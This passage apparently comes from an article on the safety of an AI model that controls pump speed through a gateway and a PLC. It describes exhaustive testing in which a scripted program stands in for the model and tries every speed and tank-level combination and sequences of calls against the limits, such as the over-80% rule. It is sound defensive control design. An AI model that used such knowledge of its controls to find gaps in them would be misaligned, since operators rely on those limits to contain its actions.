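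The utility can also test as if the model had already failed. The testers replace it with a simple program that sends whatever tool calls they choose, and check what the gateway and the PLC allow. This removes the part of the system whose possible behaviours nobody can list in full. If speed and tank level each take whole-number values from 0 to 100%, there are 10,201 combinations, and a computer connected to the spare PLC can try them all. Limits on how fast or how often the speed may change depend on earlier commands, so the testers also need to send sequences of calls.

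For the rule that lowers the speed when the tank is more than 80% full, such a test can cover every case instead of a sample. The test assumes that the level sensor is accurate and that the spare PLC runs the same program as the real one. But the result does not depend on how anyone words a work order, and it still holds when the supplier replaces the model.
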